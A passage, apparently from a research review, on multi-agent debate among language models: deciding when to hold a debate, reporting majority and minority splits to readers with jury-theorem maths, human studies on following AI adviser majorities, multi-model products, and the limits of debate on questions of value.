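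The researchers also looked for a signal in the unanimous cases by asking Llama to give one reason its answer might be wrong and to either keep or change it. Llama changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that were right. This may be due more to the prompt than to the model, but either way the replies were useless for deciding when to debate.

In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) look for signs of hesitation in a single response. One agent answers, argues for an alternative, and states its confidence in both. A small classifier then uses 41 features of the text, such as hedging words and readability, to decide whether to hold a debate. They trained the classifier on two sets of questions and tested it on six others, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the agent.

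| Questions | One agent | Always debate | iMAD | Errors debate could fix | Of these, sent to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 76.6% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 11.9% | 7.1% |
| Academic questions | 86.8% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 6.9% | 3.4% |
| School word problems | 71.3% | 76.4% | 84.8% | 19.1% | 16.2% |

The last two columns are shares of all questions. iMAD used about a third as many tokens as debating every question. It was also much more accurate on the word problems, because it skipped most of the debates that would have changed a right answer to a wrong one. On academic questions, where wrong answers often sounded fluent and confident, it missed about half of the fixable errors.

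Fan and colleagues report that up to 95.9% of iMAD's decisions were beneficial. That figure comes from a set of questions about pictures, and it counts every rightly skipped debate as a beneficial decision. Never holding a debate would have scored 95.1% on the same questions. The last two columns of the table better show whether the system can recognise an error that debate would fix.

### Reporting a split to the reader

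In the gem problem, reporting only that four agents answered 805 and one answered 595 would make 805 look reliable. A useful report could still be very short, adding only that the dissenting agent subtracted 35 because the question uses the word "fewer", and that rereading that word would settle the disagreement.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often readers would see independent, competent advisers split on yes-or-no questions. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, but at least two advisers dissent in 61% of cases. A reader who takes any dissent as a sign of failure would often reject a reliable answer.

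The size of the split still matters. If each adviser is right with probability *p*, and the majority leads by *d* votes, the majority is right with probability

$$\frac{p^d}{p^d + (1-p)^d}$$

provided both answers were equally likely beforehand. With 14 advisers and *p* = 0.7, the majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. Only the lead counts in this formula, so an 8–6 vote is no stronger than two advisers who agree. Real models share errors, which makes the formula too optimistic for them. Sasahara and colleagues suggest showing the margin together with an explanation of how much dissent to expect, and keeping any minority warning of a serious risk visible. They haven't tested this on people.

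*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports the closest experiment with human readers. The 348 participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They made a first guess, read the advice of one, three or five AI advisers, and then decided. The table covers participants who had three advisers and whose first guess disagreed with most of them.

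| Task | Switched to a right majority: 3–0 | 2–1 | Resisted a wrong majority: 3–0 | 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When one adviser dissented, participants were much less likely to follow the majority, whether it was right or wrong. With five advisers, participants improved on their first guesses after a 4–1 split but not after a 3–2 split. The experiment can't show that dissent caused these differences, because the unanimous and split cases used different questions. The advisers were simple decision trees, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o, so participants weren't weighing arguments from language models that had really disagreed.

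Other evidence is more limited. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answering quiz questions with two AI agents were more willing to adopt an answer when both agents gave it. Participants in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) saw ten responses to the same prompt and checked them against one another. One participant said frequent disagreement would lower their trust. None of these studies tests whether people decide better when they read a minority's reasons alongside the majority's answer.

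Some products already show users where models disagree. Microsoft's Copilot Researcher has a feature called Model Council, available only through an early-access programme, that gives the same question to GPT and Claude. It shows both full reports with a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what only one of them found. According to Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026), Microsoft announced Model Council in March 2026 together with Critique, in which Claude reviews a draft by OpenAI's model. Critique is the default when users let Researcher choose the model, so they have to ask for Model Council.

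Perplexity's Model Council asks three models. *Perplexity Launches Model Council to Cross Validate AI Answers Across Top Models* describes a further step that merges their responses into one answer, resolves discrepancies where it can, and shows which remain. Mozilla.ai's *The Star Chamber* does something similar for code reviews. The descriptions of these products include no evidence that users make better decisions with them.

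### Questions of value

Some questions, such as whether a school should separate pupils by ability, have no correct answer, so Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply to a vote on them. If seven of ten samples favour separation, this shows how one model tends to answer, not that separation is right or that 70% of parents would want it.

Discussion doesn't remove that tendency. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), the majority view after a discussion usually matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. The discussions also lost facts. The group's final judgement was wrong in 19.2% of everyday moral cases with a clear answer, all of which a single model had judged correctly when given the full story. Because the test included only cases the single model got right, the group could not do better, so the figure probably exaggerates the harm.

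Assigning different values to the agents helps only if the agents keep those values. *Preserving Disagreement* describes "debate capture", in which an agent that represents a minority value drops it because the majority's arguments sound more compelling. Using a different model for each value considerably reduced false consensus.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) avoids the problem by fixing the positions in advance. Each agent represents a real lawmaker and can explain that person's recorded vote but can't depart from it. A mediator model then writes a party statement that looks for common ground while keeping as much of the members' diversity as possible. Fixing positions makes sense when agents speak for somebody else, but it would be a bad rule for a question of fact.

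Many questions mix facts and values, and a report can separate them. Evidence could settle whether grouping pupils by ability raises average results, but the school and the parents should decide how much a higher average is worth if the weakest pupils fall further behind. On questions of value like this, the report should give the strongest case for each position without picking a winner. Somebody also has to decide whether a question is one of fact or value. Sasahara and colleagues argue that this shouldn't be left to an AI system alone, because treating a contested issue as settled can hide legitimate disagreement from millions of users.
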